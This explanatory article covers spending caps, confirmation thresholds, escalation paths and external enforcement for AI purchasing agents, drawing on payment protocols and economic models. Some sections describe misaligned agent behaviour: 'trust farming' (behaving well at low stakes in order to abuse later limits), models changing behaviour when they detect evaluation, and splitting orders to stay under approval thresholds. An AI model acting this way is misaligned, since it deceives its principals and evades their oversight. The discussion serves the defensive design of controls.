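# Spending limits and confirmation rules for new and established AI agents

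## How agents are given authority to spend

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf. Some agents now search for products, fill in orders and pay with money that belongs to a person or an organisation, known as the agent's principal. A consumer might have an agent reorder groceries. Firms can issue agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*. The principal must decide how much the agent may spend on its own and when a person must review a purchase.

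Giving agents authority to spend is a new practice. In Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026), Abhijeet Ramesh, who runs product development for Visa in Asia-Pacific, said that six months earlier almost nobody who shopped with an AI assistant got as far as paying, because agents could not use merchants' websites well enough to check out. Agents now buy travel, groceries, food delivery and cheap electronics. In The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, still speaks of "early days", with volumes small but rising every week. So most principals who set limits today have little experience of their own to guide them.

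### Three zones

Handing an agent a budget divides its possible purchases into three zones: the agent acts alone, a person must confirm, or the system refuses. Two numbers draw the borders. The confirmation threshold, T, is the amount above which a purchase waits until a person approves it. The spending cap, C, is a limit on what the agent may spend, per purchase or per period, and something outside the agent has to enforce it. With a per-purchase cap, a purchase of amount x falls out like this:

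- x ≤ T: the agent buys without asking.
- T < x ≤ C: the purchase waits for a person.
- x > C: the system refuses.

Unconfirmed spending is spending that no person approves beforehand. With the payments firm Sunrate's virtual card for business agents, software approves payments that fit the company's rules, passes riskier ones to a person, and flags or blocks exceptions, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*.

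Either T or C can be zero. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet lets OpenAI's agents pay by card but requires a security check for every purchase, so T is in effect zero. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). That would mean raising T. The New Indian Express reported that India's payments operator, NPCI, is discussing a scheme in which T would start above zero, with users setting rules under which an agent makes small, frequent payments, such as for groceries, without asking each time. It also reported that Paytm, an Indian payment company, connects its merchant accounts to ChatGPT on a read-only basis. The assistant can look up a refund but cannot issue one, so C is zero.

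Many consumers do not yet want agents to spend any amount without their approval. In an Okta survey reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Among early adopters, however, 62% were willing to allow this.

In Visa's design, the user sees an instruction such as "buy one pair of shoes for $200" and approves it with a biometric check, and the agent cannot exceed that amount. Because the user has approved only a maximum price and a kind of item, the agent could still buy the wrong colour. Ramesh told Mynavi News that the ordinary chargeback rules for cards would cover such a mistake.

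### What a threshold consists of

*Approval threshold*, an explainer for the advertising trade site PPC Land (Rijo, 2026), divides every threshold into three parts: what it measures, the limit, and an escalation path for requests that exceed the limit.

Most thresholds apply to the size of one purchase, but others apply to a running total, departures from a plan, or the category of decision. Categories matter because an agent can break its instructions while spending less. Suppose a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and the agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere and buys there instead. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that the new purchase is within the card limit but outside what the company approved. No dollar threshold would catch it, because the price is lower than that of the approved renewal.

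A spending limit is the maximum amount an agent may spend, and whoever delegates the authority sets it. The systems around the agent should enforce the limit, because the agent might not follow a rule that exists only in its prompt. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* makes the same point about agent permissions in general.

The escalation path is the part people are most likely to leave unfinished. It has to specify who receives the request, how that person proves who they are, and what happens if nobody answers. PPC Land's *PubMatic guardrails block AI agents from unapproved ad inventory* describes how an agent at PubMatic, an advertising technology company, stops and notifies a human approver when a decision exceeds its authority. The approver then authenticates with a one-time passcode. Without some proof of identity, any software with access to the approver's account, possibly including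 the agent, could approve the purchase.

For silence there are several possible rules. ACGP's *Runtime Governance Contracts*, part of a draft specification for controlling agents, lists four for the case where an automated check runs out of time:

- deny the action
- allow it and log it heavily
- reuse an earlier decision if there is one, and otherwise deny
- escalate to a stricter check or to a person

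The same options apply when a person doesn't answer a confirmation request, and the choice can make the confirmation threshold ineffective. Under an "allow and log" rule, the agent makes purchases that need confirmation without it whenever nobody is available to answer, such as at two in the morning on a Sunday. Denying the purchase protects the money but can leave a firm without something it needed on Monday. Rijo reports that the open-source buying agent from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, holds each booking until someone approves it, unless the operator has switched on automatic approval, which is off by default. For most firms, a reasonable rule is to hold the purchase and pass the request to a second named person after a fixed time.

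### Where the device comes from

Long before AI agents, companies had delegation-of-authority policies, under which each role has a spending ceiling and anything larger goes up the hierarchy. For example, a clerk might be allowed to commit the firm to $1,000, a department head to $25,000 and the finance director to more. A clerk who needs a $4,000 machine sends the request to the department head because the purchase exceeds the clerk's limit, not because anyone suspects the clerk of wrongdoing. Governments have written similar ceilings into procurement law.

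An agent fits fairly easily onto the bottom rung of this ladder. In *When the Ad Writes Itself* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb suggests a similar approach for advertisers, who would treat agents as they already treat the agencies that buy media for them, with a defined scope of authority, rules for making decisions, and points where a human steps in. The agent also needs someone on the rung above it. "At the end of the day, every agent has some human owner," Uri Haramati, chief executive of the software company Torii, said in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026). That owner can pass on only the authority they hold, so the department head in the firm above could not give an agent a $30,000 limit.

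An important weakness in the analogy is that a plain delegation policy ties the limit to the role, so a buyer has the same signing limit on the first day as in the tenth year. Firms can accept this partly because they interviewed the buyer, called the references and can fire or sue someone who abuses the job. Most of these safeguards are missing when an agent starts. An agent can have a track record, meaning the logged outcomes of its past actions under comparable conditions, but the old policies contain no rule for turning that record into a spending limit. Some published schemes include tiers as an attempt at such a rule. Each tier is a named set of caps and thresholds for agents at one stage.

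### A worked case from advertising

Advertising has an unusually detailed public specification of how such limits operate. The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, is an open standard that lets one company's software agent buy advertising from another's. It works in this order:

1. The buyer registers a campaign plan, including the total budget, with a separate program called a governance agent.
2. The buying agent submits what it intends to do, and the governance agent replies "approved", "denied" or "conditions".
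3. Before the purchase goes through, the seller runs a check of its own, with its own credentials, so a buyer cannot skip the step.
4. The buyer reports the outcome, and the remaining budget falls accordingly.

Each change to the plan gets a new version number, and every check applies to one version. This part of the protocol is still experimental and may change with six weeks' notice.

Rijo recounts an example from the protocol's documentation, in which an agent works on a campaign with a $50,000 budget. The agent may move up to $5,000 between sellers on its own and spend up to $20,000 per transaction. When it proposes to buy $25,000 of advertising on internet-connected television, the governance agent flags the excess and the request goes to a person, who approves it on condition that delivery reports come weekly instead of once at the end of the campaign. An audit record includes the approval,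 the approver's name and the condition.

The $20,000 figure is a confirmation threshold, not a cap, because a larger purchase can still go ahead once a person agrees. The approver also changed the agent's proposal, so the purchase that went through was better supervised.

Two purchases of $20,000 and one of $10,000, all in line with the plan, would use up the whole $50,000 without any of them requiring human review. A per-transaction threshold limits the size of a single unreviewed mistake but does very little to limit total unreviewed spending.

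The $5,000 that the agent can move freely is a tenth of the plan. IAB Tech Lab's agent can propose shifting up to 30% of a budget at once, which would be $15,000 here, though that is only a proposal. Many finance chiefs would be reluctant to allow either. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of chief financial officers were willing to have an autonomous AI suggest changes to the firm's liquidity or to when it pays its bills, but under a third would let the AI reallocate budgets itself.

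A buyer who wants to turn off mandatory human review on a plan must supply a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval less than 24 hours old. Buyers cannot turn it off for campaigns that involve housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals. Organisations can also use trial modes to see what their thresholds would have stopped before enforcing them.

This illustration comes from a manual, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how well it works. It also doesn't depend on the agent's history, such as how many campaigns the agent has run.

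### What "new" can mean

For the purpose of setting limits, an agent is new if it has no track record on the task, even if millions of people use its underlying model. A change of model, deployment, task or owner can make an agent new in this sense, and each leaves the principal uncertain about something different.

When an agent's model is replaced, the card, suppliers and instructions stay the same, but the log of past purchases comes from a system that is no longer running. The change could make the agent much better or much worse. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, and the share of attempts each model passed ranged from 28.9% to 82.2%, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents*.

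The same test gives reason not to trust a quick trial of the replacement. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, but they passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. These figures imply that about four in ten successful attempts were at scenarios the same model also failed at least once. In 54% of the failed attempts, the model still made a purchase.

Benchmarks and other customers' experience provide some evidence of how a model will perform in a new deployment, but nobody has yet seen it work with the firm's own supplier list, approval software and written instructions. A duplicate entry in the supplier list, for example, can cause a double order however good the model is.

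A firm can easily overlook that a task is new to an agent when the agent already has a log, possibly a long one. A year of buying printer paper without a mistake is good evidence about that task, but little evidence about how the agent will handle booking travel, because the log contains no non-refundable air fares.

When an agent changes owners, its record still applies, but the new owner doesn't know why the limits are where they are, what an ordinary request looks like, or whether the person named in the escalation path still works there. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer at the IT company SHI, told IT Brew that people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to close them. A new owner inherits those permissions without knowing why they were granted. Reviewing the permissions one by one makes more sense than cutting the agent's limits.

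### The running example

Suppose a firm has a purchasing agent that makes 40 purchases in an ordinary week. The small ones might be cables and paper, the medium ones office chairs, and the large ones laptops.

| Typical price | Purchases a week | Money a week | Share of purchases | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 30 | $1,200 | 75% | 20.7% |
| $200 | 8 | $1,600 | 20% | 27.6% |
| $1,500 | 2 | $3,000 | 5% | 51.7% |
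| All | 40 | $5,800 | 100% | 100% |

If an agent makes the same purchases in its first week and its third year, any difference in its spending limits has to come from what the firm knows about it.

For any confirmation threshold T, the firm can work out two quantities. Unconfirmed spending is the sum of (number × price) over the purchases priced at or below T. The number of requests that reach a person is the count of purchases priced above T. A few trial values, which are not recommendations, give:

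| Threshold T | Requests to a person each week | Unconfirmed spending each week |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | $0 |
| $100 | 10 | $1,200 |
| $500 | 2 | $2,800 |
| $2,000 | 0 | $5,800 |

Raising the confirmation threshold from $0 to $100 spares someone 30 interruptions a week and lets $1,200 through without review. Raising it from $500 to $2,000 spares two interruptions and lets through another $3,000. Dollar thresholds are useful because spending is often uneven like this, with a handful of purchases making up about half the total.

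The $5,800 is what the agent spends when everything goes right. The firm's exposure, the most it can lose before someone notices and stops the agent, may be much larger. If the agent types a quantity of 10 instead of 1, a single laptop order comes to $15,000, more than two and a half weeks of normal spending. A $500 threshold would hold that order for a person to review, but with no threshold or cap it goes straight to the supplier.

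## Why a new agent gets less authority, and when it should not

A firm that switches on a purchasing agent for the first time doesn't know how often the agent will order ten laptops instead of one. The usual response is to set a low limit and raise it if nothing goes wrong. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Nobody knows the new agent's error rate.
2. The most the firm can lose grows with the limit.
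3. Small purchases reveal faults cheaply.
4. The firm can raise a low limit later, but it cannot undo a loss.

The premises about error rate and loss are hard to dispute, because a new agent's error rate is unknown by definition and a spending cap one-tenth as large reduces the possible loss to roughly one-tenth.

A firm can return an office chair that an agent bought by mistake, but it may never recover a bank transfer the agent sent to the wrong account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as executing a financial trade, need stricter safeguards than reversible ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that buys only returnable goods could start with a higher limit than one that sends transfers.

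The claim that small purchases reveal faults is the weakest of the four. An agent that misreads the quantity field will misread it on orders for cables as well as laptops. But a firm that lets an agent buy only cables and paper won't find out whether it mishandles warranties.

### A two-month model

Suppose a firm cannot tell whether its new agent is sound or flawed. A sound agent gains the firm 5% of what it spends, perhaps by finding better prices. A flawed one loses 60% of what it spends, and the firm notices and stops it after a month. The firm can allow $10,000 a month from the start, or $1,000 in the first month and $10,000 in the second. Either way, the agent spends its full limit.

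| Plan | Result if sound | Result if flawed | Average, with a 10% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in both months | +$1,000 | −$6,000 | +$300 |
| $1,000, then $10,000 | +$550 | −$600 | +$435 |
| $1,000, then $10,000, but the flaw shows only in large purchases | +$550 | −$5,950 | −$100 |

Starting small is better here if the flaw shows in the first month, with an expected gain of $435 instead of $300. The firm gives up $450 of gains if the agent is sound but avoids $5,400 of losses if it is flawed.

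Let p be the chance of a flaw, g the gain rate and l the loss rate. Each dollar that the firm withholds in the first month costs it (1 − p) × g on average and saves it p × l. Starting small is therefore better when

p > g / (g + l)

With these numbers, the break-even chance of a flaw is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the chance is 5%, the full limit yields $650 and the small start only $492.50. The break-even point depends heavily on the loss rate, but not on the size of the limits, nor on the number of months if the firm always catches the flaw after the first month. If the firm could return most of the bad purchases and lose only 20%, the break-even point would rise to 20%, and many more new agents would deserve the full limit.

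The firm could also decide not to use the agent. Giving the agent its full limit from the start is better than not using it only if the chance of a flaw is below 14.3%, while starting with a small limit is better up to 47.8%. Between those figures, the agent is worth trying only with a low first limit.

This changes if the flaw shows only in large purchases. The small month then looks clean, the firm raises the limit, and it takes the $6,000 loss a month later. Trials often fall between these two cases. If the small month exposes the flaw with probability d, starting small yields −$100 + $535 × d, which beats the full limit only when d is above about 75%. A firm should rely on small purchases only if it is fairly confident that they would expose the flaw.

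Another option is to let the agent make large purchases from the start and have a person confirm them. If the reviewer stops half the bad spending in the first month (a catch rate of 50%), this plan yields $600 minus the cost of the reviewer's time, so it beats the small start if the reviews cost less than $165. It also works for flaws that show only in large purchases. A new agent may therefore need a low confirmation threshold but not a low spending cap.

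### Starting small to learn

Importers faced a similar problem with unfamiliar factories before AI agents existed. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) cites a survey by Egan and Mody of American buyers in developing countries, who often began with a small order for a simple product and expanded the relationship from there.

In Rauch and Watson's model, a firm that has found a possible supplier can commit to a large project, run a trial, or walk away and search again. The trial reveals with probability r whether the large project would succeed, and otherwise reveals nothing. A higher r costs more. Trials are best for suppliers with middling prospects. The firm should start the large project with a very promising supplier straight away and skip a hopeless one, much as in the two-month model. Trials become more attractive when the large project is riskier or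 when finding another supplier costs more.

Less obviously, among suppliers worth a trial, those with better prospects should get a more thorough one. An inconclusive trial delays the large project, and the expected loss from the delay is greater when the project is likely to succeed.

Rauch and Watson also point out that a buyer learns more the closer the trial order is to what it eventually wants. The firm would probably learn more about how the purchasing agent handles laptop orders from a few confirmed ones than from a month of cable orders. The agent is harder to test than the importer's supplier because the importer in the model can tell when it has learned nothing from a trial and can run another. A flawed agent that buys cables correctly looks just like a sound one, so the firm may mistake an uninformative month for a pass. How much a clean record proves also depends on how many purchases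 it contains.

The basic version of this argument needs no assumption about motives. The supplier is either able to do the job or not.

### Starting small to expose cheats

Other work on starting small assumes that the partner may be dishonest. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes of their relationship together and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray each other, without knowing each other's motives. According to a grant summary of Watson's research, low stakes help because a partner who would not gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, when there is little to steal. In a related model in *Starting Small and Commitment*, good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

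Hua (2024), in *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships*, presents a version developed with Watson that is closer to the relationship between a firm and its agent. In each period the principal sets the stakes, *a*, between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to *a*. If it betrays the principal, it gains *a* × *x*, the principal loses *a* × *c*, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows *x*.

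Suppose a month of cooperation at full stakes pays the agent $1, and the agent values a dollar next month at 99 cents today. Cooperating forever is then worth $1 / (1 − 0.99) = $100. An agent with x below $100 can stay honest indefinitely, while one with x above $100 will eventually betray the principal.

The principal wants bad agents to betray early, but they wait if the stakes rise quickly. Suppose an agent could gain x = $200 by betraying at full stakes, but only $20 now, at a tenth of full stakes. If the stakes will be full next month, waiting is worth about $198 to it. This agent would prefer to betray now only if the stakes rose by no more than about 0.5% a month, and at that rate they would take 38 years to go from a tenth to full. A less patient cheat is much easier to expose. An agent that values next month's dollar at only 50 cents would take the money now even if the stakes were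 to rise by 99% next month.

These figures suggest that a timetable alone is a poor defence against a patient cheat. The tenfold jump in the two-month model works against an agent that makes mistakes from the first day, but a strategic agent would behave well during the month of small stakes and then produce the −$100 result. Behaving well at low stakes to earn high limits and then abuse them is called trust farming.

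Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) had already described the underlying problem. When motives are uncertain, people can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation and, in some situations, from exploiting it. In the paper's loan model, the lender doesn't know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy, and Hua notes that the loans grow gradually.

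Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), players chose how to divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. According to Hua, players used small first rounds to achieve cooperation. Hua also examined loans to American small businesses and found that repeat borrowers defaulted less often than first-time borrowers. That fits the theory, but lenders presumably avoid lending again to people who defaulted, which would produce the same pattern. Limits also did not always rise with experience. In economic downturns, existing loans stalled at a low level, and first-time borrowers got larger loans than repeat borrowers.

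### Why the limit is usually a cap

A firm could restrict an agent in many ways, for example by permitting only certain amounts. Economists study this choice as the delegation problem, which Holmström first analysed in 1977. The agent knows more than the principal (here, the firm) about what the situation requires but has somewhat different preferences. The principal cannot adjust payments to reward good choices, and can only decide which actions to permit. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) gave conditions under which the best permitted set is a single interval, and showed that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

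For an agent that tends to overspend, the interval becomes a cap. Suppose the right amount for a purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the agent always wants to spend $200 more than that, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The best cap is then $800. The agent reaches it whenever the right amount is above $600, and in those cases the right amount averages $800. If the agent wanted to overspend by $400, the best cap would be $600. A principal who suspects a larger bias should therefore set a lower cap, which is another reason to give a new agent a low cap at first. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that is careless but errs equally in both directions.

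Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, extended the analysis beyond squared errors. Put in terms of spending, a plain cap is best in their simplest case if:

- the agent prefers to spend more than the principal would like
- the gap between their interests depends on the amount spent and not on the circumstances
- large needs are at least as likely as small ones
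- the agent's welfare function is never more than twice as curved as the principal's, meaning roughly that moving away from the ideal amount doesn't hurt the agent far more sharply

The condition about large needs fails for the purchasing agent in the running example, since three-quarters of its purchases cost about $40. A cap may still be the best rule, because these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. But a firm can't just cite the theorem to show that a cap is best for its own purchases.

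Amador and Bagwell also consider rules that allow exceptional actions only after wasteful administrative steps. They find conditions under which an optimal trade agreement uses a cap without such steps. A confirmation request that someone approves without reading is such a step. Confirmation is useful mainly when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't or notices a mistake.

*Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) presents a more recent model that is closer to purchasing. An organisation buys through a division that knows what the purchase is worth but is too willing to spend. The organisation does best to give the division full flexibility below a cap on expected spending. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, it only has to set a maximum price for each quantity. The division in the model is a group of people, but a firm could write the same price schedule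 for an AI agent.

### When a new name costs nothing

Within one firm, an agent's record can still be traced after a name change because the firm keeps the logs. In an open marketplace, a vendor might withdraw an agent after complaints and relaunch it under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the early internet and concluded that communities cannot avoid treating newcomers worse if new identities are free.

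In the model, randomly matched players face a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everybody can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

With permanent names, players could trust every newcomer and punish only those who had cheated in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player could cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return as a trusted newcomer. To deter that, players have to treat newcomers badly enough to cancel the gain.

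Friedman and Resnick describe an equilibrium in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is 1 − α / (2 − α), where α is the share of players that leaves, so it is about 0.95 in this case, compared with 1 if nobody leaves. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would not help much, because in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

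The loss in this example is modest, about 5%. Newcomers bear it first, then recover part of it from later arrivals once they are established. Friedman and Resnick add that slow starts, in which newcomers begin with low-stakes games, are less efficient than dues. Dues transfer value between players, while the gains lost in a slow start go to nobody. A low limit for a new agent has the same drawback. A vendor might reassure customers at a lower total cost by offering a discount for the first few months or agreeing to cover early losses.

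They consider several ways to avoid mistreating newcomers:

- An entry fee makes starting again expensive. But a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people with little money.
- A bond, which the player forfeits after misbehaving, requires a central authority to decide what counts as misbehaviour.
- An identity that the holder cannot replace restores almost full cooperation. An intermediary issues each person one name for a given community, and with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature it can do so without learning which name belongs to whom.

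For agents, the simplest equivalent would be to link the record to the vendor or owner. A vendor can rename its software in a minute, but replacing a registered company that has customers and a bank account takes more effort. If marketplaces reliably linked records this way, the ease of changing identity would be a much weaker reason for low starting limits, although buyers would still not know how well the new agent works.

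### A record from another deployment

If a million customers already use the same model, their experience should lower p, the chance of a flaw. Suppose that 4 percentage points of the 10% chance come from the model itself and 6 from the firm's own supplier list, instructions and software. An excellent record elsewhere could remove at most the 4 points. That would leave 6%, which is below the 7.7% break-even point, so the agent should get the full limit at once. If the split were 2 and 8, at least 8% would remain, and the agent should still start with a small limit.

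*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that also applies to the current situation. A benchmark result, for example, can be valid without applying to a particular firm. In Shajari's framework, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after a relevant change to its model or the software around it. So a vendor's record supports a higher starting limit only if it comes from customers who run a similar version of the agent on similar tasks. A buyer can learn little about that from the total number of purchases if the vendor doesn't say what they were.

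### Software has no career to protect

Much of the theory assumes the newcomer cares about the future. A new employee who wants to keep the job has reason to be careful in the first week, probably more than later. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* notes that in most reputation models, especially Holmström's 1982 model, the incentive is strongest at the start of a career, when there is little other evidence and each action reveals the most. This gives an employer some reason to trust a new hire. Shajari argues that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, so a firm can't count on the same early effort from software.

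The objection undermines the case for using low limits to motivate an agent. It doesn't affect the argument from learning, because a trial can reveal a misread quantity field whether or not the agent cares about promotion. Screening should be easier if the agent has no motives. An agent that is merely faulty has no reason to hide its errors until the stakes are high, so the firm can raise its limit much faster than under the models of cheating.

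Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite research in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. An agent that can recognise a trial period might therefore behave differently during it, even without a career to protect. The people who build and sell agents do respond to ordinary incentives, so making the vendor pay for some of the losses an agent causes would supply part of the incentive the agent lacks.

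### The advantage of incumbents

Low limits for new agents also protect a firm's existing agents from competition. In Rauch and Watson's model, a buyer that knows its supplier is good will turn down a somewhat better new one because the new one might fail. The American buyers in Egan and Mody's survey commonly took on new suppliers only when their current ones could not meet changed requirements or when they expected to outgrow them.

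The two-month model shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose the firm has a proven agent that earns 5% on $10,000 a month, or $500. A new agent would earn 6% if sound, but it has a 10% chance of being flawed and losing 60%. The firm gives it $1,000 in the first month and goes back to the old agent if it fails. If the old agent stands idle during the trial, the firm loses $6 on average that month instead of making $500. Switching then doesn't pay off until the seventh month, so a manager with a quarterly target would keep the old agent.

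Most of that cost comes from leaving the old agent idle. If the old agent spends the other $9,000 during the trial, the firm makes $444 on average in the first month, $56 less than usual. It expects to make $590 a month after that, so it comes out ahead by the end of the second month. The new agent still starts with a tenth of the old one's limit, but the limit now gives the firm little reason not to try it.

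## Choosing what to limit and where to enforce it

A firm has to decide what a spending limit measures, whether or not new agents get a lower limit than established ones. Firms usually limit the price of a single purchase, because cards and delegation policies already work that way, but this doesn't cap total spending. If an agent with a $100 limit orders an $80 item, gets no confirmation from the supplier's website, and tries again until it has placed 40 orders, it spends $3,200 without any order exceeding the limit.

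### What each kind of limit stops

| What the firm limits | A failure it stops | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per purchase | A $15,000 laptop order | An $80 order placed 40 times |
| Total per rolling period | Repeated orders, once they reach the total | One bad purchase that fits within the total |
| Purchases per minute or day | A fast retry loop | A single large mistake |
| Units per order | Ten laptops instead of one | A "unit" that turns out to be a case of 24 |
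| Permitted sellers and categories | A payment to a fake shop | The wrong item from a permitted seller |
| Recurring commitments | A $30 monthly subscription that costs $360 a year | A cheap printer that needs expensive ink |
| Irreversible actions | A transfer to the wrong account | A returnable chair that nobody returns in time |

The most an agent can spend in a day is either its daily cap or its per-purchase cap times the number of purchases it may make that day, whichever is smaller. If it may make 15 purchases of up to $2,000 each, they could total $30,000, so a $4,000 daily cap would limit its spending to $4,000. If each purchase is capped at $100 instead, the total can't exceed $1,500, and the agent would never reach the daily cap.

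A cap on total spending can be slow to stop a retry loop on its own. The purchasing agent in the running example spends $5,800 in an ordinary week, so its weekly cap has to be at least that high. If the loop starts on Monday morning, it can spend the whole $3,200 without reaching the cap. A limit of five purchases an hour would hold the loop to $400 in the first hour, and it would rarely block normal work because the agent makes about eight purchases on a working day. If nobody noticed the refusals, though, the loop would still reach $3,200 after eight hours. A better remedy for this fault is to give each request a reference number that the payment system accepts only once, so that the firm pays for a single $80 purchase.

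Totals should cover a rolling period, such as the past 24 hours. With a $500 cap per calendar day, an agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

Splitting is harder to stop than retrying. An agent that needs confirmation above $100 could split a $900 order into ten $90 orders, perhaps only because small orders go through and large ones wait. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which three $90 purchases each pass a $100 approval rule but together break a $250 daily total. The paper compares this to rules on transaction structuring, which apply to a series of related transactions rather than to each one separately.

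A firm can apply the confirmation threshold to the total an agent has spent with one seller in the past day. However, this can require people to review routine purchases. If a purchasing agent makes about six $40 purchases a day and three go to the same supplier, someone has to review $120 of cables and paper. An agent could also avoid the rule by splitting an order between sellers, so the firm still needs to check the agent's total spending across all sellers.

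For subscriptions, the firm should compare the limit with the whole commitment, which is the price times the number of payments due before it can cancel, plus any cancellation fee. Otherwise an agent that signs one $30 monthly contract a week will have committed the firm to $1,560 a month by the end of the year. If the card expires, the payments stop, but the firm may still owe the money.

Whether a firm can reverse a purchase depends partly on how often it checks its accounts. A 14-day return period gives little protection to a firm that checks once a month. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, suggests that irreversible or regulated actions may need a person's approval whatever their value.

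### Limits that are not about money

An agent can do damage without spending anything. The purchasing agent might email 500 suppliers for quotes, or delete half the supplier list while removing duplicates. Spending caps would stop neither, so the firm also needs limits on messages sent and records deleted. For deletions, the firm could set a daily limit and keep deleted records recoverable for a month.

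Some designs enforce such limits cryptographically. *MAGIQ* (2026) proposes a system for governing agents in which the user sets how many messages another agent may exchange with theirs. Each message uses up one code from a fixed series, so the agents cannot exceed the limit unless both are corrupted.

Computing costs money too, but the bill often comes from a different company than the one that issued the agent's card. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their computing budgets. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

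It is hard to cap the exact cost of a model call, because nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost to be safe. For reasoning models, the main limit has to be the provider's own controls rather than this method, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on output length doesn't cover.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) also suggests limiting activities, such as the number of times a coding agent may write, test and fix a program. A limit on attempts is easier to check than a limit on cost and often stops the same loop.

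### Keeping the limit outside the agent

*Agent Contracts* distinguishes soft enforcement, in which a prompt tells the agent how much of its budget is left, from hard enforcement, in which a separate program halts the agent. Soft limits can help an agent plan its spending. The program in *Agent Contracts* checks consumption after each action, so an action that uses a lot could still exceed the limit, and a payment therefore has to be checked before the money moves.

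Several companies can run that check, including the card issuer, the wallet provider and the shop.

#### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a limited use. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a guide from a corporate card company, describes four steps:

1. The agent asks the issuer for a card and proposes a spending limit, permitted merchant categories and an expiry date.
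2. The issuer checks the request against the firm's policy and returns the card details.
3. When the agent pays, the issuer checks the amount, the merchant category, the number of recent transactions and the region. It declines the payment if any check fails.
4. The charge reaches the firm's accounts with a label that identifies the agent.

A card that works for a single purchase would stop the retry loop after the first $80 charge, because the issuer would decline every later one. But the agent requests its own card in the first step, and with ten $100 cards it could spend $1,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the combined value of all the cards an agent can request. Merchant categories describe the seller's business, not the item, so a limit based on them would still allow the agent to buy a gift card from a permitted office-supply shop.

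An agent with a card for a single transaction can still buy the wrong thing from the right seller at the right price, so Ramp's guide goes too far in claiming that such a card eliminates any risk of error or overspending.

#### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, limits agents with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user permits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent buys something while the user is away:

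1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate that lists the conditions for the purchase. A screen that no language model controls shows it to the user, who approves it.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact cart.
4. The company that holds the payment details, such as a wallet provider, checks the payment against the user's conditions and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the cart.
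5. The agent receives signed receipts that report success or an error.

The checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses AI for the rest of its work. A merchant that cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions can send the purchase back to the user.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the conditions in a signed mandate can include a price range, permitted payees, exact quantities, a total budget and a maximum number of repeat payments. For example, a monthly subscription could stop after 12 payments. Whoever checks the budget needs a record of earlier payments under the mandate as well as the signed document, because all of those payments count towards the total.

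Developers also need to check the units. The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, but its example budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who confused the two would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

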